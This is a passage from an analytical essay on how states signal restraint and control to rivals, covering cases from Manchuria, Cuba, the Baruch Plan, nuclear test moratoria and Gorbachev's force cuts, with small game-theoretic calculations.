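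The American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, knew of the split in Tokyo and based his policy on it. He wrote in his diary in September that he wanted to help the foreign minister, Kijūrō Shidehara, whom he considered on the right side, and to avoid giving Japanese nationalists something to exploit. He was probably right about Shidehara's wishes, but Shidehara did not command the Kwantung Army, and Japan's constitution placed military operations under the emperor, not the cabinet. Stimson had good evidence about t, but the danger came almost entirely from q.

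Stimson and the League may also have given Shidehara the benefit of the doubt because they had few alternatives. Their governments were struggling with the Depression and did not want to fight Japan.

Tokyo still had some control over the Kwantung Army. In late November, the general staff recalled troops advancing on Jinzhou, and they turned back. But the cabinet fell in December, and the Kwantung Army took the city in January. Foreign governments could therefore reasonably ask why Tokyo had not used its authority earlier. Part of the reason was that many senior officers in Tokyo shared the Kwantung Army's aims and objected mainly to its timing.

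### Cuba, 1962: a shot that Moscow had not ordered

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent a letter suggesting he would withdraw them if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba.

The next morning, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had authorised the shot without orders from Moscow when they could not reach their commander, Issa Pliyev.

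Kennedy and his advisers didn't know that Moscow lacked full control over its officers in Cuba, so they treated the shot as Moscow's decision and struggled to reconcile it with Khrushchev's letter. A second, tougher letter had arrived that day, demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey, and some of them wondered whether hard-liners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev.

Khrushchev was confused too, and wrote to the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, the next day as if Cuban forces had fired. An American U-2 had also strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October, which Kennedy had not ordered either. Khrushchev complained that Moscow could have mistaken it for a bomber.

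Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States should destroy the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. That evening, his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would promise not to invade and would quietly remove its missiles from Turkey within months. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. His defence minister told Pliyev that his forces had been too hasty and ordered them not to fire on American reconnaissance planes.

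### Why did Cuba end differently?

Kennedy held back because waiting a day would do little harm and retaliating might have started a nuclear war, not because he understood the split better than Stimson had. In July 1914, by contrast, Moltke and his counterparts believed that a delay could make them lose the war.

The officers in Cuba also had no policy of their own. They misjudged the situation while American planes were overhead and they expected an invasion, and they obeyed when Moscow told them to stop. The Kwantung Army, by contrast, wanted Manchuria, and Moltke wanted a war that he thought inevitable. In the calculation, one unauthorised shot from Cuba was therefore much weaker evidence that another would follow than an unauthorised act by either of them.

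Finally, after the shot, Khrushchev had the missile sites dismantled, which a leader without control could not have done. Soviet crews began almost at once, and American planes photographed the work. In Manchuria, by contrast, a further advance followed each Japanese promise to withdraw.

Luck also mattered, because if Anderson's death had led Kennedy to bomb the missile site, the Soviet officers might have fired back before new orders arrived. Kennedy's patience came as much from ignorance as from insight, and one crisis can't show how often receivers will be so patient.

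### How a leader can show control

A leader can reduce doubts about both their intentions and their control by acting against the faction in a way that visibly hurts their own position. Arresting or dismissing a popular general is evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive leader who meant to use the general later would lose more by it. If the general complies, it is also evidence that the leader is in charge, whereas a speech condemning the general is evidence of neither good intentions nor control.

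In March 1951, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman was preparing to propose a ceasefire when his commander, General Douglas MacArthur, publicly threatened to carry the war into China. Truman dismissed him on 11 April, although polls found that most Americans disapproved. Truce talks began in July. The front had settled into a stalemate by then, so the dismissal can't explain much of the move to talks, but it left little doubt that Truman decided American policy.

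Japan's leaders did nearly the opposite in 1931. The commander in Korea who had sent troops across the border kept his post and later became prime minister. In October, the authorities uncovered a plot by army officers to overthrow the government, and the ringleaders were confined only briefly.

Such leniency may come from fear. Arafat risked losing Palestinian support if he cracked down too hard on Hamas, and naval officers murdered Japan's prime minister in May 1932. A crackdown may be too risky even for a restrained leader, just as very large concessions are too risky for restrained states in Kydd's model.

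Arafat's later efforts suggest that a crackdown can rebuild trust. After he acted more firmly and attacks became rarer, Israeli support for the peace process rose from 44% in August 1997 to 57% in October 1998. That month Netanyahu signed the Wye agreement, despite ten Hamas attacks since July. The agreement tied Israeli withdrawals to Palestinian action on security, so Israelis did not have to rely on Arafat's intentions alone.

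Other domestic policies can reassure foreigners too. A game-theoretic model published in 2026 explains why they may be safer for the sender than military gestures. A state that withdraws troops suffers if its rival takes advantage, but a government that frees political prisoners gains or loses about the same whatever its rival does.

Let β be the share of a step's payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. Suppose a restrained state values taking the step at 2 for its own sake and not taking it at 1, and that the rest of its payoff comes from the stag hunt. If it is certain that the rival will defect, it gets 2β − (1 − β) by taking the step and β by not taking it. It will therefore take the step whenever β is above one half, however large the step is. Even a state that completely distrusts its rival may thus be willing to make a dramatic domestic reform, whereas in Kydd's game it would be willing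 to make only a tiny concession.

The step is informative only if what a government wants at home is linked to what it wants abroad. The link need not be very strong, and its direction depends on who is watching.

The main evidence for the model comes from the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. He let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in December 1986, relaxed censorship and allowed many more Soviet Jews to emigrate. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. All this began before December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Kydd considers that treaty the first important costly signal.

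A second case shows that policies can reassure without being liberal. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that he was a communist agent, and the United States at first withheld its support. Park suppressed communists and pushed through economic reforms. In October the American ambassador reported that the new government "offers much hope", and Kennedy received Park at the White House the next month.

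These two cases fit the theory, but its creators chose them to illustrate it. Gorbachev was also making concessions in arms talks, so it is hard to separate the effects of his reforms at home from those of the concessions. Park badly needed American aid, so even an insincere ruler in his position would have had reason to repress communists.

Signals of cooperation are better evidence of what leaders want than of whom they control. Gorbachev's dismissal of several conservatives from senior posts in September 1988 comes closest to a signal of control. A senior CIA analyst later said that after that year nobody could dismiss the changes as rhetoric. Yet in August 1991, the defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup and held Gorbachev captive for three days. American officials had been right to trust him, even though he was not the only one who could decide how Soviet forces were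 used.

### When a leader blames the faction

A leader may also exaggerate a faction's power. Putnam notes that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can plead that the people at home would never accept less. Kydd and Walter make the related point that a population may prefer hard-line representatives, who will reject deals that it would accept itself and so may get a better offer.

Robert Kennedy may have used this tactic in 1962. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow, Kennedy warned that some American generals were eager for a fight and that the president was under strong pressure to retaliate. The pressure was real, but mentioning it also gave Khrushchev a reason to settle quickly.

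An aggressive leader can let a faction attack and then deny responsibility by claiming to be too weak to stop it. Since an attack does less damage to trust in a weak leader, every leader whose side has just attacked would like to seem weak. A claim of weakness is therefore not credible unless something else supports it.

A leader who convinces B that the attack was not deliberate also convinces B that q is high. If B tolerates a risk of at most 0.2 and comes to believe that q is 0.3, it will forgive the leader but still refuse to rely on the leader's promises. The excuse is therefore most useful after small attacks, when B is deciding whether to retaliate, and least useful when B must decide whether to leave itself open to a decisive attack.

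B can also look at who keeps the gains. A leader too weak to punish a general may still be able to refuse what the general has won, pay compensation or let outsiders see what happened. Japan's cabinet paid for the unauthorised troop movement from Korea within a day. Some ministers may have felt they had no choice, but a foreign government could not tell whether they had agreed to the move or felt unable to oppose it.

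## Moratoria and offers that left the weapon in place

A leader with full control over a weapon may still offer restraint that is easy to undo. A moratorium is a declared pause in testing, building or deploying that leaves the capability in place. How well it protects a rival depends on how fast the pausing state could resume and how fast the rival could notice and respond. Suppose A needs three months to resume and B needs eight months to catch up. B would be behind for five months if it saw A start preparing, and for all eight if A prepared in secret.

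### The Baruch Plan: whose safeguard goes first?

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. The United States would keep its bombs and know-how until this system was working, with punishments that no great power could veto. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share the know-how.

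Baruch said that a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon. He estimated that a state that broke his plan might take several years to get the bomb if it started from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish its own violators, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Security Council. In July, Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control* in the Papers Past archive.

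Each side asked the other to give up its safeguard first. The American safeguard was the bomb. The Soviet Union had no bomb, so it relied on its veto and on secrecy, which hid both its weaknesses and its bomb programme. Baruch's plan would have removed the veto and opened Soviet territory to a survey of resources while the American bombs were still in place. Gromyko's plan would have destroyed those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

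Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the order of steps in the American plan as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could learn a great deal about Soviet resources and then abandon the process halfway with little loss. An aggressive United States could therefore have made the same offer as a restrained one. Gromyko's proposal was no more informative, because a ban on atomic bombs would not have required the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, whatever its intentions.

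An earlier American draft, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, was meant to reduce this problem by spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. But it too let the United States continue its atomic work until the authority existed, and the United States would still have known more than anyone else about making bombs.

American officials also considered unilaterally stopping bomb production. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)*, describes a secret October 1946 memo by the physicist Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser. Tolman expected the Soviets to reply that production was continuing in secret, or that the United States already had a large stockpile. He also warned that stopping with great publicity and later starting again would do more harm than never stopping.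 The stockpile was very small, and Wellerstein notes that the United States had no assembled bombs through 1947. Publishing the stockpile's size might have answered the suspicion that it was large, but it would also have shown how weak the American monopoly was.

Each government read the other's offer much as Tolman expected. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram that June and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

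Stalin's papers show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat after that. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the country's position looked weak because it appeared to oppose verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then had no chance in the Security Council.

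Both countries had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected.

A fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, including conflicts over other parts of the world. The episode is better evidence of how rivals interpret such offers than of whether a better offer would have succeeded.

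### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout from tests. On 31 March, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had finished its most extensive test series only days earlier.

In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had promised "in bold headlines" not to test, but had added "in small type" that it might test if the United States went ahead with its own series. He pointed out that the United States had announced that series long before and was about to begin it. If both sides had stopped then, the Americans would have lost months of tests and the Soviets almost nothing.

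Eisenhower's offer had a similar weakness. On 22 August, just after the main American test series ended, he proposed a one-year pause that would begin when negotiations opened on 31 October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that all three nuclear powers used the remaining weeks for last-minute tests.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
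| Announced a halt | 31 March 1958 | 22 August 1958, to start on 31 October |
| Tests just before the announcement | Its most extensive series so far | A long series in the Pacific, from April to August |
| Last test before the pause | Early November 1958 | 30 October 1958 |
| First test after the pause | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 underground, 25 April 1962 in the atmosphere |

The United States did give up something that autumn, because it stopped testing on time without completing its last series. The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days. In a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue the pause for the time being. Continuing the pause was better evidence of restraint than the original announcement, because a government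 that wanted to resume testing could have used the Soviet tests as an excuse.

### What the two sides kept

Neither side gave up any weapons, and both went on designing new ones. When the American pledge expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would announce any decision first and would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. At Los Alamos, these included secret experiments in which the nuclear energy released was less than the energy of a pound of explosive. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter had said that December that officials should privately think of the pause as continuing from week to week.

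The Americans also kept their test sites. *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down* (Bankhardt, 1959), a draft statement for the Atomic Energy Commission, explains that digging had continued in Nevada so that underground tests could begin within a few months of a decision. Some 400 contract workers maintained the mothballed Pacific site. But when one of the weapons laboratories asked in spring 1961 to install cables and instruments in Nevada so that it would be fully ready, officials refused because the political situation was too sensitive.

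The New Zealand Press Association reported in *Atom Tests* that the Soviet Union had promised in August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb six months later. Moscow could then argue that the condition for its restraint no longer held, although neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing.

Secret preparation for new tests turned out to be a greater danger than the secret testing that American officials worried about. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, began two days later, and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records an estimate by an American official, Dr Scoville, that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had worked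 hard on designs since 1958.

Soviet design work during the pause does not prove that Khrushchev had planned from the start to break it. Such work would also have been useful to a government that was only unsure whether the pause would last, and the Americans were doing it too. In September 1961, the CIA (1961) judged that the Berlin crisis had almost certainly played a major role in the decision to resume testing. Burr and Montford add that Khrushchev, like the American presidents, was under pressure from his own military to test.

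### Kennedy's case against uninspected pauses

President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later. American tests in the atmosphere began nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. In *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), an address of 2 March, Kennedy explained why he had decided to hold atmospheric tests and promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

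Kennedy argued that such a pause favours the side that can prepare in secret. Some people had suggested trying another pause while keeping American laboratories ready to respond. Kennedy replied that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word.

If Kennedy was right, a pause of this kind has a serious flaw as a signal, because it harms a restrained state more than an aggressive one. A state that honestly stops will lose scientists and skills, while one that plans to resume can keep its scientists busy preparing to do so.

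Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to make his case sound strong. The pledges had not banned preparations, and the United States had kept its Nevada site ready enough to resume testing within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. His argument applies better to atmospheric tests, which needed ships, aircraft and a distant island site.

The Soviet gain was also limited. Kennedy said that the tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, although another series without an American response might. When the Soviets announced that they would resume testing, he had declared the existing American stockpile wholly adequate for defence. The United States could therefore misjudge its rival and still recover. It might not have been able to recover if the pause had covered the last stage of work on a decisive weapon.

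### Did the pause help to produce the 1963 treaty?

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The moratorium arguably helped them reach that agreement.

Burr and Montford's account contains much of the evidence for this view. The talks that began with the pause continued after it collapsed. By spring 1960, the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty banning all but small underground tests, with a further moratorium on the small ones, but not on the number of inspections or the length of that moratorium. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May, and the chance of agreement at that month's summit disappeared. In 1959, during the pause, the United States had also first suggested a ban that excluded underground tests, which is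 the form the final treaty took.

But Khrushchev rejected such a ban until late spring 1963, so the pause cannot explain why he changed his mind. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits public alarm about fallout, which grew after the tests resumed. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments, and both had reason to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

The treaty also avoided the question of inspections, which had defeated the earlier talks. Khrushchev did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered the country's relative weakness. Other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance, but had much more trouble telling a small underground test from an earthquake. The moratorium seems to have helped mainly by giving negotiators time to find terms that required little trust, but it did not persuade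 either side to rely on the other's word.

Kennedy returned to a moratorium in June 1963, announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev praised the speech, and the three governments signed the treaty eight weeks later. The new pledge was consistent with Kennedy's earlier argument in one respect, because the United States would have noticed a Soviet test in the atmosphere, although it could still have missed the preparations.

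### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It accused Russia of breaking it with the 9M729 cruise missile and said Russia had already deployed several battalions equipped with it. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres.

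President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. In September 2019, he wrote to NATO members and other governments, inviting them to make the same promise. NATO, which had formally backed the American accusation in December 2018, dismissed the offer as not credible.

The problem for NATO was that Russia's moratorium did not require it to remove any 9M729 missiles, because Russia maintained that they were legal. NATO members would have agreed not to deploy missiles they did not yet have in Europe, while Russia kept the ones NATO believed were already there. Even if Russia meant to threaten Europe with the 9M729, it would have been glad to make that bargain.

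Unlike allies who wanted to ignore the offer, President Emmanuel Macron of France said in November 2019 that he had not accepted it but thought it could be a basis for discussion. In October 2020, Putin improved the offer, saying that Russia was willing to keep the 9M729 out of its European territory and proposing that each side inspect some of the other's sites. This would have restricted the missile that NATO was worried about. But the launchers were mobile, so Russia could have driven them back within days or weeks, and Russia still denied that the missile had ever broken the treaty. The two sides never tried the inspections, so it is impossible to know whether Russia would have allowed useful ones.

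The moratorium covered deployment, and Russia kept developing new missiles. In November 2024, it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. By then, the United States had sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines for exercises and announced plans to station such weapons in Germany from 2026.

On 4 August 2025, Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing the American deployments. By the end of the year, Belarus said that Oreshnik missiles were on duty on its territory. In October, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August, and Ukrainian officials reported that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. A flight of that length would far exceed the range Russia had claimed for the missile and would support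 NATO's reading.

Russia can argue that its promise was always conditional and that the United States had broken the condition. That may explain why the moratorium ended when it did, but it doesn't address NATO's original objection, which concerned missiles Russia had deployed before the moratorium began.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits.

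The New START treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe its main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and took no steps that would upset the nuclear balance. He mentioned American plans for missile defence, including interceptors in space.

Both countries would have gone a year without adding warheads, but they would have kept thousands in storage and many missiles with room to carry more. They could have started loading extra warheads onto bombers and submarines within weeks or months. With enough time, each could have roughly doubled its deployed force.

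The offer also left out several kinds of weapons that New START had never limited:

- Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which American estimates put at between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads
- the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile
- the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead

Putin announced successful tests of the Burevestnik and the Poseidon in October 2025, about a month after making his offer. The tests did not break the terms he had proposed, but they showed how much Russia could do within them.

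President Trump told reporters that October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer. In January 2026, he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," and added that he would get a better one. When it expired, he called for a new treaty and did not accept Putin's offer. American critics objected that the offer did not restore inspections and left out China, whose arsenal was growing quickly. Supporters thought that a year of restraint would do the United States little harm and give negotiators time.

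Russia's foreign ministry said just before the expiry that neither side was bound any longer. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The limits now depended on each government's own choice, and no inspectors were there to count the warheads on each missile.

The offer is weak evidence of Russia's intentions, because a restrained Russia and an aggressive one would both have had reason to avoid a race to load more warheads for a year. Russia was fighting an expensive war in Ukraine, and the race might have favoured the United States, which had many missiles carrying fewer warheads than they could hold. That is not necessarily a reason to refuse the offer, since a limit that suits both sides can be useful even if neither trusts the other.

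### The pledge not to test anti-satellite missiles

In April 2022, the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had joined the pledge, including Canada, Japan, Britain and all the members of the European Union. In December 2022, 155 countries supported a United Nations resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. Russia and China voted against it, objecting that the promise did not stop anyone from developing, building or using such weapons. They preferred their own proposed treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States had shown in 2008 that one of its missile-defence interceptors could destroy a satellite, and it kept those interceptors,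 so it gave up less by forgoing tests than a country that had never carried one out. The pledge was still useful as a promise not to create more debris, and other countries could easily see whether the United States kept it.

### What can a rival learn from a pause?

A pause in testing can show that a state is willing to lose data or time. It is most informative when the state has tests ready and good reasons to carry them out, as the United States did in November 1958. A pause just after a completed series is the least informative, because even a state that plans to resume may need a year or more to study the results.

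Trust may also grow as a pause continues. Suppose a restrained state has a 2% chance of ending its pause in any six months, and an aggressive state has a 10% chance. The chance that the pause lasts three years is then about 89% for the restrained state and 53% for the aggressive one. If it does last that long, a rival that initially assigned a probability of 0.4 to the state being restrained should raise it to about 0.53.

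That calculation assumes that an aggressive state is tempted to resume throughout the pause. If it needs three years to prepare its next weapons, it has no reason to resume earlier, and its three quiet years reveal nothing about its intentions. A rival can't tell these cases apart from the time since the last test, so it needs to know what is happening in the laboratories and at the test sites.

A pause can also prevent a war without building any trust, if the decisive option is still under development. In the earlier example from Patell and Guest's model, B attacked because it expected to lose 12 by waiting and only 10 by going to war. If a pause cuts the chance that A will get the option in the coming year from 20% to 10%, B's expected loss from waiting that year falls to 6. B can then wait, even though it trusts A no more than before.

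A pause gives B only time. B can safely wait only if A would need longer to finish the weapon after the pause ends than B would need to notice and respond. A pause in testing or deployment cannot provide that delay when the weapon already works and is in service, as NATO believed of the 9M729 missile.

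## Cuts that gave up part of the capability

A state with a working weapon can still reassure a rival by giving up part of that capability. The cut may be evidence of restraint. It may also reduce the harm the state can do, which makes the rival safer whatever the state intends.

Suppose B thinks A is aggressive with probability 0.5. B would lose 100 if it waited and A was aggressive, and 10 if it went to war now. B's expected loss from waiting is 50, so it attacks. If A first gives up 80% of its ability to harm B, the worst loss from waiting falls to 20 and the expected loss to 10. B no longer has a reason to attack, even though it still thinks the probability that A is aggressive is 0.5.

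Both types of A might make this cut. As before, A's payoff from war is −10, and full dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive A. If an aggressive A keeps everything, B attacks and A gets −10. If it makes the cut, B waits, and A can still use the remaining fifth, which might be worth 20. A restrained A gets −10 by keeping everything and 0 by cutting. B therefore learns nothing about A's type from the cut.

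The same calculation gives the size of cut that B needs at each level of trust.

| B's trust in A | Share of the harm that A must give up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.67 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | None |

B would wait after a 90% cut even if it had no trust in A. If B started with a trust level of 0.4 and relied only on signals, it would need a signal that a restrained A was 13.5 times as likely to send as an unrestrained A before it would wait.

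A cut helps only if it reduces the harm A can do, so scrapping 800 of 1,000 missiles would not help if the remaining 200 could destroy B just as surely. B also has to believe that the cut is real. Suppose B sees a 10% chance that an aggressive A has secretly kept everything. After an announced cut of 80%, B's expected loss is 0.5 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) = 14, so it attacks. A would have to announce a cut of about 89% to prevent that. If B put the chance of cheating above 20%, it would attack even if A announced that it had destroyed everything.

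A cut can also reveal A's type if B's alternative is milder than war. Suppose B would respond to an uncut arsenal by building up its own forces, which would impose a loss of 5 on either type of A and reduce an aggressive A's prize from 100 to 60. An aggressive A would get 55 by keeping its weapon and 20 by cutting, so it would keep the weapon. A restrained A would cut to avoid the loss of 5.

### Gorbachev's cuts in Europe

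The Soviet Union of 1988 was closer to this milder case, because the United States was not considering a preventive attack. On 7 December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. He said it would do this unilaterally, without waiting for the East–West talks in Vienna, according to the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988). Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991. In all, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, and the Soviets later raised the tank figure to 5,300. Gorbachev promised to remove 10,000 tanks across Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union.

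Critics thought the totals unimpressive. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put Soviet strength at 5,096,000, so the cut was about 10%, and the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many military personnel as the United States. It was also running short of recruits and might have had to shrink its forces anyway. In November, NATO had counted 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and about 16,400 of its own. After a cut of 10,000 tanks, the Pact would still have about two and a half times as many as NATO.

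The kind of units and their location mattered more. NATO's main fear was a sudden attack by Soviet forces already in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Divisions further east would have taken days or weeks to arrive, and NATO would probably have seen them coming. A Soviet tank division had roughly 330 tanks, so the six divisions accounted for only about 2,000 of the 5,000. The rest had to come from divisions that stayed, which would make them less able to attack.

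Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* explained that an invader would need such troops to seize points deep inside NATO territory and get its army across Western Europe's rivers. Giving them up would have been a great loss if the Soviet Union planned to invade, but a small one if it only wanted to defend itself.

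### When did Americans change their minds?

The first official reactions were cautious. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the announcement supported Gorbachev's claim that Soviet policy was defensive. Fred Iklé, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, warned in the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the West would gain almost nothing if the Soviets dismissed only their worst-trained troops and scrapped only their oldest tanks. He wanted to see units leave and equipment destroyed before counting the speech as evidence.

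Western publics seem to have relaxed sooner than their governments. In cables published by the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials complain to an American envoy, Paul Nitze, that defence spending would be harder to maintain because the public felt less threatened by the Soviet Union.

President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and wanted time to review policy. Some members of his administration suspected that Gorbachev was trying to split NATO. The National Security Archive argues that by hesitating, the administration lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. By May, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), European allies were pressing Bush to respond. At a NATO summit that month, he proposed limiting American and Soviet troops in Europe to 275,000 each.

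Kydd tracked American opinion of the Soviet Union through the views of politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials. According to Walsh's summary in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (2007), Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect on American beliefs. Opinion changed after the Soviet Union accepted American terms on intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut its conventional forces and let communist governments fall in Eastern Europe. Kydd found the same trend from the liberal left to conservatives such as Reagan.

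Walsh accepts that costly signals changed beliefs but argues that beliefs alone do not explain the American response. In 1990, the Bush administration persuaded NATO to scrap its nuclear artillery and adopt a less threatening strategy, but it was much less generous with money. Its aid to the reforming governments of Poland and Hungary included only $100 million and $25 million, respectively, for private business, while a Senate committee approved a three-year package of $1.2 billion for the two countries. Walsh attributes the difference mainly to Bush's concern about the budget deficit. A small reward for restraint therefore does not necessarily mean that the rival doubts the sender.

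### Did the cuts reveal anything about Soviet aims?

Other explanations give less weight to Gorbachev's wish to reassure. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to retrench. Some of Reagan's admirers credit the American military build-up, which made the competition more expensive.

Economic need can explain why Gorbachev wanted cuts, but an aggressive leader short of money could have dismissed construction troops or disbanded units deep inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev's cuts included the forces best placed to attack Western Europe, which is the strongest reason to accept Kydd's reading of them.

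The withdrawals aren't conclusive evidence of peaceful intentions, because an aggressive Soviet Union might have accepted a few years of weakness while it rebuilt its economy. Moscow had no formal obligation to finish them, and trains could have brought the tanks back. Returning the tanks became much harder after the revolutions of 1989, when new governments in Czechoslovakia and Hungary asked Soviet troops to leave. By letting those revolutions happen, Gorbachev gave up the territory from which a surprise attack would have started.

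The December speech also came after American opinion had begun to change. The 1987 missile treaty had brought inspectors to Soviet bases, and in May 1988 Reagan had said in Moscow that he no longer considered the Soviet Union an evil empire. The cuts probably strengthened a belief that was already growing, but we can't measure from the record by how much. Walsh notes that scholars still dispute whether the period fits Osgood's GRIT.

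### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In autumn 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union made much deeper cuts in their tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant mainly for use on or near a battlefield. Bush announced the American cuts on 27 September, and Gorbachev replied eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were political promises rather than a treaty.

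| Type of tactical weapon | American promise | Soviet and Russian promise |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missiles on land | Destroy all the warheads | Destroy all the warheads, and nuclear mines too |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw them, destroy some and store the rest | Withdraw them, destroy some and store the rest |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | None | Move the warheads to central storage and destroy some |
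| Bombs for other aircraft | None | Destroy half, under Yeltsin's extension |

Both sides moved quickly. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, reports that Russia had withdrawn all its tactical nuclear weapons from other countries by spring 1992. By July, the United States had removed all of its own from South Korea and all but some aircraft bombs from Europe. Together, the two countries took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service.

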